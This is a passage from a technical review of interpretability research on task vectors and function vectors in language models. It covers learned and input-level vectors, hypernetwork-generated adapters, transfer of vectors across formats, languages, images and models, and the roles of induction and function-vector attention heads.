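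The reconstruction worked in five of the eight models and failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B. Even where it works, the test is indirect. The sum counts every head equally, regardless of how much attention the head gives to the last token, and it puts the outputs of all later layers back at the layer of the original injection. Adding each layer's part of the sum at its own layer would be closer to what happens in the model, but it gave lower accuracy. Yang and colleagues think accuracy fell because the size of hidden states changes from layer to layer, which makes it hard to choose the right injection strength.

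Their ablation gives more consistent evidence. They scored each head after the injection layer by

$$|a| \cdot \left|\frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial a}\right|$$

which is large when the head has a large output and a small change in that output would shift the probability of the correct answer. They then set the outputs of the top 10% to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this is about 50 of the 512 heads in the upper half of the model. Accuracy fell far more than when they removed the same number of random heads, and the result held in all eight models.

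This shows that the vector's effect depends on a small share of the heads, but not that those heads are specialised for task vectors. The score identifies heads that matter for the correct answer while the vector is present, and some of them might matter just as much for any prompt with the same correct answer. Removing them from runs with demonstrations, or from runs on unrelated tasks, would help to test this.

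The location of these heads does fit the formula. In every model, many of them are just above the injection layer, and five of the eight models have a second cluster near the top. The important heads attend more to the last few tokens, where the vector is, than randomly chosen heads do. Randomly chosen heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, which is common for inactive heads.

### From an arbitrary direction to the answer words

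Passing a learned vector through the unembedding shows which words it would favour if no more layers followed. For SST-2, a vector from layer 24 of the 32-layer Llama 3 8B gives "positive" and "negative" in several spellings, while a vector from layer 8 gives fragments such as "tring" and "erk". The layer 8 vector still works, so later layers must transform it into one that favours the answer words.

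Yang and colleagues asked how simple that change is. They added slightly different versions of $\theta$ at a given layer, recorded how the final hidden state changed, and fitted a single matrix $M$ so that

$$M\theta \approx h'_{\text{final}} - h_{\text{final}}$$

A transformer layer isn't linear, so nothing guarantees that one matrix can stand in for all the layers above the injection. To test the fit, they used $M$ to construct a new vector from scratch. If $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the unembedding's rows for "positive" and "negative", the new vector is

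$$\hat\theta \propto M^{\top}(u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}})$$

which is the direction that should raise the scores of both words together if $M$ is right. Injected at the same layer, it did about as well as the original learned vector at most layers.

They then split $M$ into a rotation, which changes a vector's direction, and a stretch, which changes its length. In an invented example, a vector has two numbers. The first raises the score of "erk", and the second raises the scores of "positive" and "negative" equally. An early vector $(2, 0)$ seems to favour "erk", but the later layers rotate it to $(0, 2)$ and stretch it to $(0, 3)$, which adds 3 points to the score of each answer word. A late vector $(0, 2)$ already points in the right direction and only needs the stretch.

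The real vectors behaved similarly. Applying only the rotation to early vectors brought them much closer to the answer words, after which they decoded to words such as "positive". The rotation changed a vector's direction less when the vector was injected at a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the switch between the two patterns came between layers 18 and 20. But in Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, even late vectors decoded mostly to irrelevant words.

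The constructed vector treats "positive" and "negative" alike, so the choice between them must come from how the model processes the review. On SST-2, the vector seems to do little more than make the model answer with one of those two words. A test on other tasks supports this. Yang and colleagues took the vector for SNLI, whose answers are "true", "maybe" and "false", and tried it on the six other tasks. It scored at most 1.3% on five of them and 46.2% on RTE, whose answers are "true" and "false". Guessing between those two words would score about 50%, so the vector got the model to answer RTE in the right words but no more accurately than chance, though Yang and colleagues call this performance nontrivial.

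It is unclear how far this applies to other kinds of task. The fitted matrix and the rotation come from SST-2, which has only two possible answers. In an antonym task, each query has a different answer, so a vector for that task can't work by favouring a fixed pair of words.

Yang and colleagues also argue that learned vectors recover the essence of in-context learning, because they move hidden states along a path similar to the one demonstrations produce, with the same change at layers 18 to 20. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because anything that makes the model choose between "positive" and "negative" should bring its late hidden states closer to those two words. Stronger evidence would be that learned vectors point in the same direction as extracted ones or depend on the same heads.

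### Two vectors at the input

A learned task vector still requires someone to choose a layer and a token. In *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) avoid this choice with a method called STAVE, which adds trained vectors to the input before the first layer. The effect of these vectors then passes through every layer of the model.

STAVE trains two vectors per task. The readout vector goes to the last token of the prompt and to any words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The context vector goes to the remaining tokens, apart from a few such as the marker that opens the text. If $e_t$ is the input vector of token $t$, and $v$ is the trained vector for its group of $N$ tokens, the new input is

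$$e'_t = e_t + \frac{v}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The division keeps the total size of the change the same for short and long prompts.

It also explains why a single vector for all tokens does badly. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and only the last one affects the error. A vector shared by all ten is divided by $\sqrt{10}$, so the last token gets about a third of the change it would get from its own vector, and the rest goes to tokens that don't affect the error. In the image-and-text model Idefics2, Ding and colleagues found that the readout tokens accounted for 76% of the gradient, but a shared vector would give them less than 2% of the change. Most of the change would go to the 64 image tokens.

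Direction matters as well as size. On Hendel's 18 text tasks, the changes that would help the readout tokens were almost at right angles to those that would help the context tokens, so one vector can't help both. Two vectors beat one by 43.7 points on the tasks where the directions were least aligned, and by 27.5 points where they were most aligned.

Ding and colleagues train each vector on two versions of every prompt, one with demonstrations and one without, and add the two errors. Accuracy on the 18 tasks, averaged over GPT-J, LLaMA 7B and three Pythia models, was as follows.

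| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query alone | 12.5% |
| 1 demonstration | 64.3% |
| 5 demonstrations | 86.8% |
| 15 demonstrations | 90.8% |
| Function vector | 48.2% |
| Hendel's hidden state | 75.8% |
| Prefix tuning | 63.9% |
| LoRA | 77.7% |
| Prompt tuning, best of three placements | 83.9% |
| SITE | 91.0% |
| STAVE | 91.5% |

SITE injects head outputs from runs with demonstrations and learns which heads should receive them, much like the method of Saglam and colleagues. STAVE scored half a point higher than SITE, although SITE was marginally ahead on LLaMA 7B. STAVE also scored 0.7 points higher than prompting with 15 demonstrations, but it had up to 256 labelled queries per task for training and 64 more for choosing its settings.

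The low scores for the older methods should be read with some caution. LoRA did worse than five demonstrations despite having the same 256 training queries, and its standard deviation over three runs was 2.4 to 5.1 points, depending on the model. Ding and colleagues chose its learning rate from two values for each task. For STAVE, they chose settings that varied across learning rates from 0.01 to 0.5, two training lengths, several batch sizes and a separate rate for the context vector. A wider search might have helped LoRA too. In Yang and colleagues' test, LoRA came close to the learned vector with far fewer trained numbers. The 18-task comparison leaves out Yang's learned vector, so it doesn't show whether two vectors at the input beat one at a well-chosen layer.

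The vectors seem mainly to bring out answers the model already has. On a set of questions about images, the first word of the correct answer often ranked highest among the task's possible answers before any training, but Idefics2 almost never produced it. The readout vector alone was enough to make the model answer. The context vector alone improved the ranking but rarely changed the output. Accuracy was highest with both vectors.

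### Prompts unlike the ones used in training

A trained vector can fail on a kind of prompt it wasn't trained on. On three of the text models, Ding and colleagues trained vectors only on prompts with demonstrations, only on prompts without them, or on both, and tested each version on both kinds of prompt.

| Training prompts | Tested on the query alone | Tested with one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
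| With demonstrations only | 79.7% | 92.1% |
| Without demonstrations only | 91.5% | 88.9% |
| Both | 92.1% | 92.2% |

If users will only send bare queries, leaving demonstrations out of training lowers the score by half a point. The drop can be much larger on other tasks. On image captioning with LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, vectors trained without demonstrations scored 135 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions. Adding one demonstration to the prompt reduced the score to 11. Two earlier methods that add trained components to every layer fell from about 135 to below 5. STAVE, trained on prompts with and without demonstrations, fell from 139 to 134.

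Extra context in the prompt may not help a model with such an addition, and may even hurt its performance. Yang's learned vectors could have the same weakness, since most of them were trained only on bare queries.

### Ten demonstrations against two stored vectors

Ding and colleagues measured computing time on questions about images, using Idefics2 on a single H200 graphics processor. They timed prompts with 8 and 16 demonstrations, and the figures below for ten demonstrations are interpolated between those two.

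| | Ten demonstrations | Two stored vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed per query | 1,250 | 128 |
| Time to the first answer token | 1.79 s | 0.10 s |
| Time for a 20-token answer | 2.42 s | 0.56 s |
| Peak memory | 33 GiB | 16.5 GiB |

With the stored vectors, the model produces the first token about 18 times as fast and a 20-token answer about four times as fast. The speedup is smaller for the full answer because each further token takes about the same time either way. Running the model with the vectors takes as long as running it on the bare query.

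These timings are without caching. A cache would have to hold the demonstrations' keys and values, so its size follows from the number of tokens. The language model inside Idefics2 has 32 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, so each token needs

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 = 65{,}536$$

numbers, or 128 KiB at two bytes each. The ten demonstrations add 1,122 tokens, which makes 140 MiB per task. The two vectors take up 32 KiB. For a service with 1,000 tasks, that is the difference between about 147 GB and 33 MB.

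Text demonstrations are much shorter than images. Ten country-capital pairs of eight tokens each would need a cache of 10 MiB, and the model would process them quickly. Replacing text demonstrations therefore saves little time unless they are long or numerous. Kwon and colleagues saved 0.2 seconds per query by replacing 30 demonstrations. At that rate, about 300 queries would make up for a minute of training with Yang and colleagues' method, if the two groups' hardware was comparable. Collecting a few hundred labelled examples may well cost more than the computation.

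The differences among the trained methods are smaller. LoRA took 0.116 seconds to produce the first token and 33.6 milliseconds for each later token, while STAVE took 0.098 seconds and 23.9 milliseconds. LoRA also needed 67 MiB of storage. Ding and colleagues ran LoRA as a separate addition, so merging it into the weights would remove its extra time, both here and in the SST-2 test.

### Generating the addition from a description

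All these methods need labelled examples and a new round of training for every task. Several groups are trying to avoid both with a hypernetwork, which is a network whose output is the weights of another network. It reads a description of a task and produces a LoRA addition for it. In the notation of *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), the addition for matrix $m$ of layer $i$ is

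$$\Delta W_{i,m} = \Psi_{\phi}(x, i, m)$$

where $x$ is the instruction and $\phi$ stands for the hypernetwork's own weights. During training, the hypernetwork generates an addition, the main model uses it to answer, and the error in the answer flows back through the addition to adjust $\phi$. The main model stays fixed. A user who then writes a new instruction gets a new addition without any further training.

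The designs differ mainly in how they process the description and how they divide up the weights they generate. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes two of the earlier ones. Text-to-LoRA uses one small network for all parts of the model. This network takes a representation of the task, the layer and the type of matrix, and generates the weights for each part independently. Generative Adapter starts from the main model's hidden states, so it can use that model's understanding of the text, but it needs a separate generator for each layer. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) also processes the text with the frozen main model, then generates the weights for all layers jointly in one pass.

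According to *SHINE* (2026), the hypernetwork's job is difficult because it has to translate the meaning of a text into precise weight changes, do so quickly, and produce a very large output. A rank-8 addition to two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers contains about 4.2 million numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as a single task vector. *Zhyper* (2025) addresses the size by splitting the addition into factors, and its hypernetwork takes a description and the layer as input.

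According to *vSFT* (2026), one advantage is that people can store and edit these additions as ordinary text and turn them into weights only when needed. *vSFT* uses a hypernetwork to update an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) after a supervisor comments on its work. *LatentSkill* converts written skills for agents into weights.

For a short task description, this seems to offer little advantage over putting the description in the prompt, which takes little compute and works well in post-trained models. The hypernetwork also needs training on many tasks first, and it may produce a poor addition for a task unlike those. The case for it is stronger with long texts, such as a manual or a detailed skill that an agent would otherwise have to reread at every step.

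## Reusing a vector in another format, language, modality or model

A task vector is more useful if it works on prompts different from those it was extracted from. Todd's function vectors kept much of their effect in new templates, but those templates all asked the model to produce a word. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested a larger change, from open-ended questions to multiple choice.

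### The same concept in two formats

The experiments used seven relations between words, called concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories (apple → fruit), causes and effects (rain → wet), translation, past tense, and plurals. Each concept appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice English prompts where the answer is a letter. There were 50 prompts for each combination of concept and prompt type, or 1,050 in total. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

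For each prompt, Opiełka and colleagues added up the outputs of the few heads with the largest average indirect effects across all three formats. They compared the resulting function vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different concepts had an average similarity of 0.90 when they came from the same type of question. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles if one came from an open-ended prompt and the other from a multiple-choice prompt.

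The split remained when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the chosen word instead of its letter, so the letters don't explain it. In Llama 3.1 70B, three heads ranked in the top ten for every format, but even their outputs for the same concept were nearly at right angles between the two types of question, so the split isn't only due to the formats using different heads.

Opiełka and colleagues take this as evidence that function vectors contain something like "antonym in multiple-choice format" and no general code for "antonym". The evidence supports the format-specific content well, but not the absence of a general code. If vectors for different concepts in one format already have a similarity of 0.90, the part that differs between concepts can make up only about a tenth of a vector's squared length. Even if that part were identical in both formats, it would raise the similarity between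 formats to only about 0.1. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would be a better test for a shared part.

### Choosing heads by similarity instead of effect

To look for heads that respond to the concept whatever the format, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Save the head's output at the last token of every prompt.
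2. Compute the cosine similarity for every pair of prompts, about 551,000 pairs in all.
3. Give each pair a 1 if both prompts show the same concept, in any format, and a 0 if they don't.
4. Compute Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists of numbers.

If $a_i$ is the head's output on prompt $i$, the score is

$$\text{RSA} = \rho(S, D), \qquad S_{ik} = \cos(a_i, a_k), \qquad D_{ik} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{same concept} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

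The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is a concept vector.

Three invented heads show how this differs from ranking by indirect effect. Each outputs four numbers.

| Head | Antonym, open-ended | Synonym, open-ended | Antonym, multiple-choice | Synonym, multiple-choice | RSA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, −1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 1) | (0, 0, 3, −1) | −0.5 |
| 2 | (3, 0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 3, 1, 0) | (0, 3, −1, 0) | 0 |
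| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |

Head 1 has a separate code for each format. Suppose the later layers use its second number in open-ended prompts and its fourth in multiple-choice ones. Its average output will then restore the right answer in both formats, so its indirect effect will be high in both, although none of its numbers means "antonym" in general. A head can therefore cause the right answer without representing the task independently of format. The indirect effect depends on how the later layers use an output, and measuring it doesn't involve comparing outputs between formats.

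Head 3 gets a perfect RSA score, but its indirect effect is zero if the later layers don't use its output. Head 2 has a number for the concept that stays the same in both formats, but the larger differences between formats lower its RSA score. A low RSA score therefore doesn't prove that a head lacks a general code.

In the real models, the top heads in the two rankings were mostly different, though they were in similar layers. The top five never overlapped, and the top 20 shared between 0 and 4 heads. The rankings overlapped more further down. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 100 shared 28 heads, compared with the 10 expected by chance.

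Measuring indirect effects within one format might favor heads tied to that format. To check, Opiełka and colleagues took each head's average output from one format and inserted it into prompts of another, whose demonstrations no longer showed the concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top five heads again included function-vector heads and never concept-vector heads. The best head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right answer in open-ended English prompts by 23 percentage points, so it must carry something both formats can use. From open-ended English to multiple-choice prompts, the best head added only 2 points.

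### Steering with both kinds of vector

For the steering test, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts with three demonstrations of one concept followed by two of English-to-French translation. The model usually continued with a translation, and they tried to steer it back to the first concept. The table shows how antonym vectors affected Llama 3.1 70B when the query was "salty". Without a vector, the model gave "sweet" a probability of 2%.

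| Format the vector came from | Largest gain with the function vector | Largest gain with the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", which begins a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The same pattern held more widely, with function vectors having the larger effect when the formats matched and concept vectors having smaller but steadier effects. One reason may be that Opiełka and colleagues multiplied every vector by 10 or 15, depending on the model, before injecting it, which also amplifies any information about format in the vector.

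Concept vectors did almost nothing on zero-shot prompts, so they can't replace demonstrations, which is what researchers designed task vectors to do. They seem to strengthen a concept that the prompt already shows, but they can't introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest, without testing either idea, that the heads behind concept vectors might detect a concept while the function-vector heads carry it out, or might be a backup the model rarely uses.

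### Across languages

A vector taken from prompts in one language can encode that language as well as the task. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of a French translation almost as much as those from French prompts. Function vectors therefore seem to contain a general signal for answering in a foreign language. Concept vectors had almost no such effect. When Opiełka and colleagues wrote the steering prompts in Spanish, concept vectors from English antonyms made the model more likely to give Spanish antonyms, though the effect was weaker than in English.

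*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) is more favorable to function vectors. Vectors for classifying emotions pointed in very similar directions whether the demonstrations were in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian, and a vector from one language also worked in others. This transfer is better evidence than the similarity that the languages share a representation of the task. The similarity alone is weak evidence, because in Llama 3.1 70B even vectors for different concepts had a similarity of 0.90 when the question type stayed the same. A vector for some other classification task would be a useful comparison.

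Translation is a special case because the output language is part of the task. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) describes related work that splits translation into identifying the target language and finding a sentence with the same meaning, each handled by a small set of heads. If the two parts are separate, a researcher could in principle replace the target-language part and keep the meaning part.

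### Between text and images

*Finding Visual Task Vectors* (Hojel, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows that task vectors also exist in MAE-VQGAN, a model that works only with images. MAE-VQGAN fills in the missing quarter of a two-by-two grid. The other three quarters hold an example image, the same image after some change, and a new image. The model has to make the same change to the new image.

Such a model doesn't read its input from left to right, so it has no last token where one could look for the task. Hojel and colleagues averaged each head's outputs for each task, then searched for the best combination of heads and image regions to insert the averages into. Even ignoring the regions, 512 heads can be combined in $2^{512}$ ways, far too many to try. They therefore gave each candidate a probability of being included, tried random combinations on ten images, and used REINFORCE, a reinforcement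 learning algorithm, to make combinations with low error more likely.

| Task and measure | One demonstration | Vectors chosen by indirect effect | Vectors chosen by REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the foreground, overlap with the correct area (higher is better) | 0.338 | 0.230 | 0.353 |
| Brightening a dark image, error (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.825 | 0.458 |
| Adding color, error | 0.618 | 0.895 | 0.453 |
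| Filling in a missing patch, error | 0.550 | 1.750 | 0.480 |

The vectors beat the demonstration, but the comparison favors them because they average over many examples, while the prompt had room for only one. The gap between the last two columns is more interesting. REINFORCE tests positions together, so it can find combinations that ranking by indirect effect misses. The method also helped in a language model, Llama 2 7B, which scored 95.2% on country capitals with vectors chosen by REINFORCE, 82.5% with vectors chosen by indirect effect, and 95.1% with ten demonstrations.

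Luo and colleagues moved task vectors between text and images, using Hendel's method in models that accept both. Their six tasks included naming a country's capital from its flag and naming an animal's young from a photograph. They took a vector from five text examples, such as "Greece : Athens", and injected it into a prompt containing only an image. Always giving the most common answer among the examples would score 14%.

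| Model | Text examples in the prompt | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 18% | not supported | 32% | not supported |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 18% | 31% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 43% | 51% | 31% |

For image queries, the text vector did better than the text examples it came from. Much of this advantage arose because models given the examples in the prompt often described the image or repeated the input instead of following the pattern. On three sets of everyday questions about images, Idefics2 handled text examples in the prompt better, and the vector's lead was smaller, with 69% for the vector and 63% for the examples.

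With text queries, vectors from text examples scored 65% in Idefics2 and vectors from image examples 42%, so text was the better source for both kinds of query. The lower accuracy on image queries may not come from moving the vector, because the model also has to recognise the flag or the animal. Luo and colleagues suggest that this extra step also makes vectors from image examples noisier. The gap between the two sources was largest for naming an animal's young from a photograph, where the text vector scored 62% and the image vector 3%.

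A vector can move from text to images but not from open-ended questions to multiple choice. One difference is that Luo and colleagues changed only the input when they went from text to images. The answer was still a word after "A:", so a vector that also contained the answer's format would work just as well. Multiple choice also makes the model compare options, even when the answer is a word.

### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

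In most of these tests, a vector counts as successful if it raises the probability of the right answer. It could do this without carrying the intended task, for example by making the model's current answer less likely. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, designed an experiment to distinguish vectors that carry the task from those that raise the probability in some other way.

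The experiment used the post-trained Qwen2.5 7B and three sets of 16 symbols: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and four-digit binary strings. Each set wraps around, so the letter after p is a. The three operations were giving the next symbol, giving the previous one, and giving the mirror image (the first symbol becomes the last, and so on).

Suppose the operation to move is the switch from "next" to "previous", and the source is the number 3. Shan subtracted the model's hidden state when asked for the number after 3 from its hidden state when asked for the number before 3. She then added the difference to the hidden state of a prompt asking for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the operation, probability should move from "j" to "h". In symbols, with $x$ for the position of the source symbol,

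$$\Delta(x) = h_{\text{num}}(\text{previous}, x) - h_{\text{num}}(\text{next}, x)$$

$$h' = h_{\text{let}}(\text{next}, \pi(x)) + \Delta(x), \qquad \pi(x) = (x + 5) \bmod 16$$

Because of the shift by five, 3 goes with "i", the letter at position 8 when counting from 0, and not with "d". If the difference carried only the answers to the number question (2 instead of 4), it would favor "c" over "e" and do little to favor "h".

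Shan measured how much of the gap between the two answers each addition closed, where 0 means no change and 1 means the full change that asking for the previous letter produces. The results below are averaged over both directions, numbers to letters and letters to numbers.

| Vector added | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Difference for the right operation | 0.55 |
| Difference for a wrong operation, same length | 0.29 |
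| Random directions, same length | 0.03 |
| Nothing (four checks on the software) | 0 |

Only about half of the effect is specific to the switch from "next" to "previous", because a wrong operation produced the other half. With random directions as the only control, nearly all of the effect would have seemed to come from the operation. The specific part was larger from numbers to letters (0.37) than from letters to numbers (0.16).

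Shan fixed the rules in advance. Each of the 36 candidates combined wording, symbol sets and a switch between operations, and had to pass on two separate sets of prompts. Five passed on the first set and three on the second, but only the one described here passed on both. Most of the failures aren't evidence against transfer, because the model did the underlying tasks reliably enough to test transfer for only 12 candidates on the first set and 6 on the second.

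The result comes from only two layers of one model. Shan repeated the test with different software and got the same numbers, but this adds no new data. She recorded the rules privately, not in a public registry. The method also computes a new difference for every symbol, so the result doesn't show that a single stored vector could have the same effect.

### Between models

Vectors transfer most easily between two models when one was built from the other. Davidson and colleagues could inject a post-trained model's vectors into its base version, at least in the larger models. Vectors also transfer from a language model to a vision-language model built on it. Luo and colleagues took vectors from text examples in Mistral, the language model behind Idefics2, and injected them into Idefics2 with image queries. Idefics2 scored 52% with these vectors and 51% with its own. LLaVA scored 37% with vectors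 from its language model, Vicuna, and 32% with its own.

Models trained separately have no such common ground. Their hidden states may differ in length, and the tenth number in one has no particular relation to the tenth number in the other. Researchers therefore run both models on the same texts and fit a map from the hidden states of model A to those of model B:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b$$

A steering vector $\delta$ is a difference between two hidden states, so the offset $b$ cancels:

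$$\big(M(h_A + \delta) + b\big) - \big(M h_A + b\big) = M\delta$$

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this rule, then rescales $M\delta$ to length 1 so that the injection strength keeps its meaning. A direction for reading a concept out of a hidden state must give the same score after mapping as before, so it needs a different rule, which uses the transpose of the map from B to A. The two rules agree when the map is a rotation, because a rotation's inverse is its transpose.

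A rotation transfers simple content between models quite well. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested vectors that each raise the probability of one word, across 56 pairings of models from different families. Halfway through the receiving model's layers, a rotated vector ranked the intended word first among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the model's own vectors. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used a rotation to move facts from an English-only model into models trained on other single languages. This achieved most of the effect of inserting the receiving model's own hidden states.

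Instructions about how to answer may transfer less reliably. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that set the answer's language in the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 and moved them to the 9-billion-weight version. Some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all. None of these experiments moved a function vector or one of Hendel's vectors between separately trained models, so it is unknown how accurate those vectors would remain.

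Kwon and colleagues come closest, with a method they call the linear task vector. Despite the name, it stores a matrix $W$ and computes a new vector for every query:

$$v(x) = W h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the final hidden state for the bare query. They fit $W$ on 256 unlabelled queries so that $v(x)$ predicts how 30 demonstrations would change that state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix averaged 75.2% on their eight classification sets, compared with 63.5% for the bare prompt and 55.7% for a single fixed vector in the same place.

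Moving the result from Qwen 2.5 72B to the 7B version involved aligning the two models through their scores for the words in their shared vocabulary, so the method is hard to apply to models with different vocabularies.

| Qwen 2.5 model and method | Average accuracy on eight classification sets |
|---|---|
| 7B, bare prompt | 58.8% |
| 7B, its own linear task vector | 73.6% |
| 7B, linear task vector from 72B | 80.0% |
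| 7B, 30 demonstrations | 80.6% |
| 72B, its own linear task vector | 80.0% |

On average, the small model did as well with the transferred vector as the large model did with the same method, but no better than with its own demonstrations. Results varied widely by task. In telling subjective sentences from objective ones, where the large model learns much more from demonstrations than the small one, accuracy was 23.7 points higher with the transferred vector than with the small model's own vector. In classifying questions, the large model does worse with demonstrations than the small one (75.4% against 87.0%), and the transferred vector lowered accuracy by 13.2 points.

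## What different attention heads contribute to a task

Todd and colleagues identified function-vector heads by their effect on the answer, which doesn't reveal how those heads work. The prevailing explanation of in-context learning at the time relied on induction heads, whose workings researchers understood much better. The two groups overlap little, and they matter for different things.

### How an induction head works

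Suppose a text contains the tokens K T R M and then K again. An induction head makes the model predict T, because T followed K the first time. It depends on another head in a lower layer:

1. A previous-token head copies into each token's hidden state a record of the token before it. T's hidden state now records that K came just before.
2. At the second K, the induction head searches for a token whose hidden state records a K before it, and finds T.
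3. The induction head copies T's identity into the hidden state of the second K, which raises the score of T as the next token.

If T comes next, the same steps predict R, and so on to the end of the repeated passage. The procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so it works equally well on names, computer code and random strings.

An induction head is less obviously helpful for the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, Chile → Santiago, France → Paris, Egypt →". At the last arrow, it attends to the tokens that followed the earlier arrows. It can raise the scores of Tokyo, Santiago and Paris, which are the right kind of answer but wrong for Egypt. It can't copy the correct answer, Cairo, because Cairo isn't in the prompt.

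In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) trace the case for induction heads to work by Olsson and colleagues in 2022. The initial evidence in that work came from small models with one to three layers and no feed-forward blocks. These models became better at using context when induction heads appeared during training, and worse when the researchers removed the heads. The researchers measured use of context by how much more accurately a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is different from measuring how well it does a task from demonstrations.

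Induction heads are still commonly described as particularly important for in-context learning. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes them this way, but it explains how the heads form in two-layer transformers and doesn't test how much larger models depend on them.

### Two lists of heads in twelve models

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, which range from 70 million to 7 billion weights. They gave every head two scores. The function-vector score is the head's indirect effect, averaged over many tasks. For the induction score, they made a sequence of 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, repeated it as $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$, and computed

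$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} c(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

where $c(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the share of attention that a repeated token gives to the token that followed its first occurrence. They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and divided by the total attention, so that the score lies between 0 and 1. With random tokens, a model's knowledge of language is no help in guessing what comes next, so the score picks out heads that look up the earlier occurrence.

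Yin and Steinhardt classified the 2% of heads in each model with the highest induction scores as induction heads, and the 2% with the highest function-vector scores as function-vector heads. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the twelve models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

Induction and function-vector scores are correlated, however, so the two kinds of head are distinct only at the extremes. In most models, the average function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and the average induction head has a higher function-vector score than the same share. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a function-vector head at the 93rd percentile of induction scores would rank about 72nd, outside the top 20 but well inside the top 100.

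### Removing each kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1 to 20% of a model's heads with their averages to find out which heads few-shot performance depends on. They then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. They had not used any of these tasks to compute the function-vector scores.

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing function-vector heads hurt performance most, but removing induction heads also hurt more than removing random heads. As they removed more heads, the gap between function-vector and induction heads narrowed. This could be because the function-vector and induction scores are correlated, so a long list of induction heads includes many function-vector heads.

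They therefore repeated the experiment with what they call exclusion, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function-vector heads. In Llama 2 7B, removing 10% of the heads by induction score would now mean skipping the 20 or so strongest function-vector heads and removing the heads with the next-highest induction scores instead.

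When heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads were left in place, removing the other induction heads had little effect on few-shot accuracy. In models with more than 1 billion weights, it reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing the other function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference grew with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million weights. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that induction heads seemed important in earlier studies because a few of them are also function-vector heads.

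The comparison favors function-vector heads because researchers select them for raising the probability of the right answer on few-shot tasks, and then measure few-shot accuracy. Testing on different tasks makes this less circular but doesn't remove the advantage. Induction heads are selected by where they attend in random text, so they may not affect any answer. Exclusion also leaves any head on both top-2% lists in place in both experiments, so neither experiment can measure what those heads contribute. The result therefore shows that heads which only do induction contribute little to few-shot accuracy in the larger models, but function-vector heads may still rely on some matching and copying of their own.

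### Predicting later tokens is a different ability

Yin and Steinhardt also repeated their ablations with the older measure, which they call token-loss difference:

$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

Here $L_{50}$ and $L_{500}$ are the model's errors on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, averaged over 10,000 texts. If the error is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, $\Delta$ is 0.4. A larger $\Delta$ means the model gains more from the extra context. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads lowered $\Delta$ more than removing function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy. The difference was smaller in larger models. Most of the disagreement with the earlier work therefore arises because the two groups use "in-context learning" to mean different abilities.

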